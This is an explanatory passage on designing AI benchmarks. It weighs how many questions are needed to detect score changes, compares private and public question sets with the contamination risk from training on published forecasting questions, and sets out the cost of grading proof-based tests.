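An evaluator who can afford only 1,000 new questions a year has to choose between frequent tests and precise ones. With about 83 questions a month, a change from one month to the next would have to be about 22 points for the test to detect it reliably. With one set of 1,000 each year, a change between years would have to be about six points. But a yearly set soon becomes too old for new models. A set from January 2026 could not be used to rule out memorization by Claude Fable 5.1, whose training cutoff is five months later.

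Keeping questions private lets an evaluator give the same set to one model after another. Detecting a three-point difference could then take about 1,700 questions in total instead of 4,400 in each of two periods. But the developer of a commercial model still receives the questions during the test. Outsiders also cannot check the questions for mistakes, which is a serious drawback if 8% of them are flawed, as the outside forecasters found in the automatic set. Once forecasting questions resolve, privacy does little to hide the answers, because the outcomes are in the news.

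Reusing published questions saves the work of writing new ones, but it is safe only with models that cannot have trained on them. Karger and colleagues explicitly allow developers to train on ForecastBench's old questions and answers, so those questions are a poor test of later models. They can still be used to test older models that have not changed.

How much money reuse saves depends on how the answers are graded. Once somebody has resolved a forecasting question, software can score any number of models on it for almost nothing, but every new mathematical proof needs its own review. If First Proof gave its October problems to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to measure progress since June, the model might cost about $100 to run, judging by what it cost on the second batch. Grading its ten proofs at October's pace would take at least 12 days of reviewers' time.
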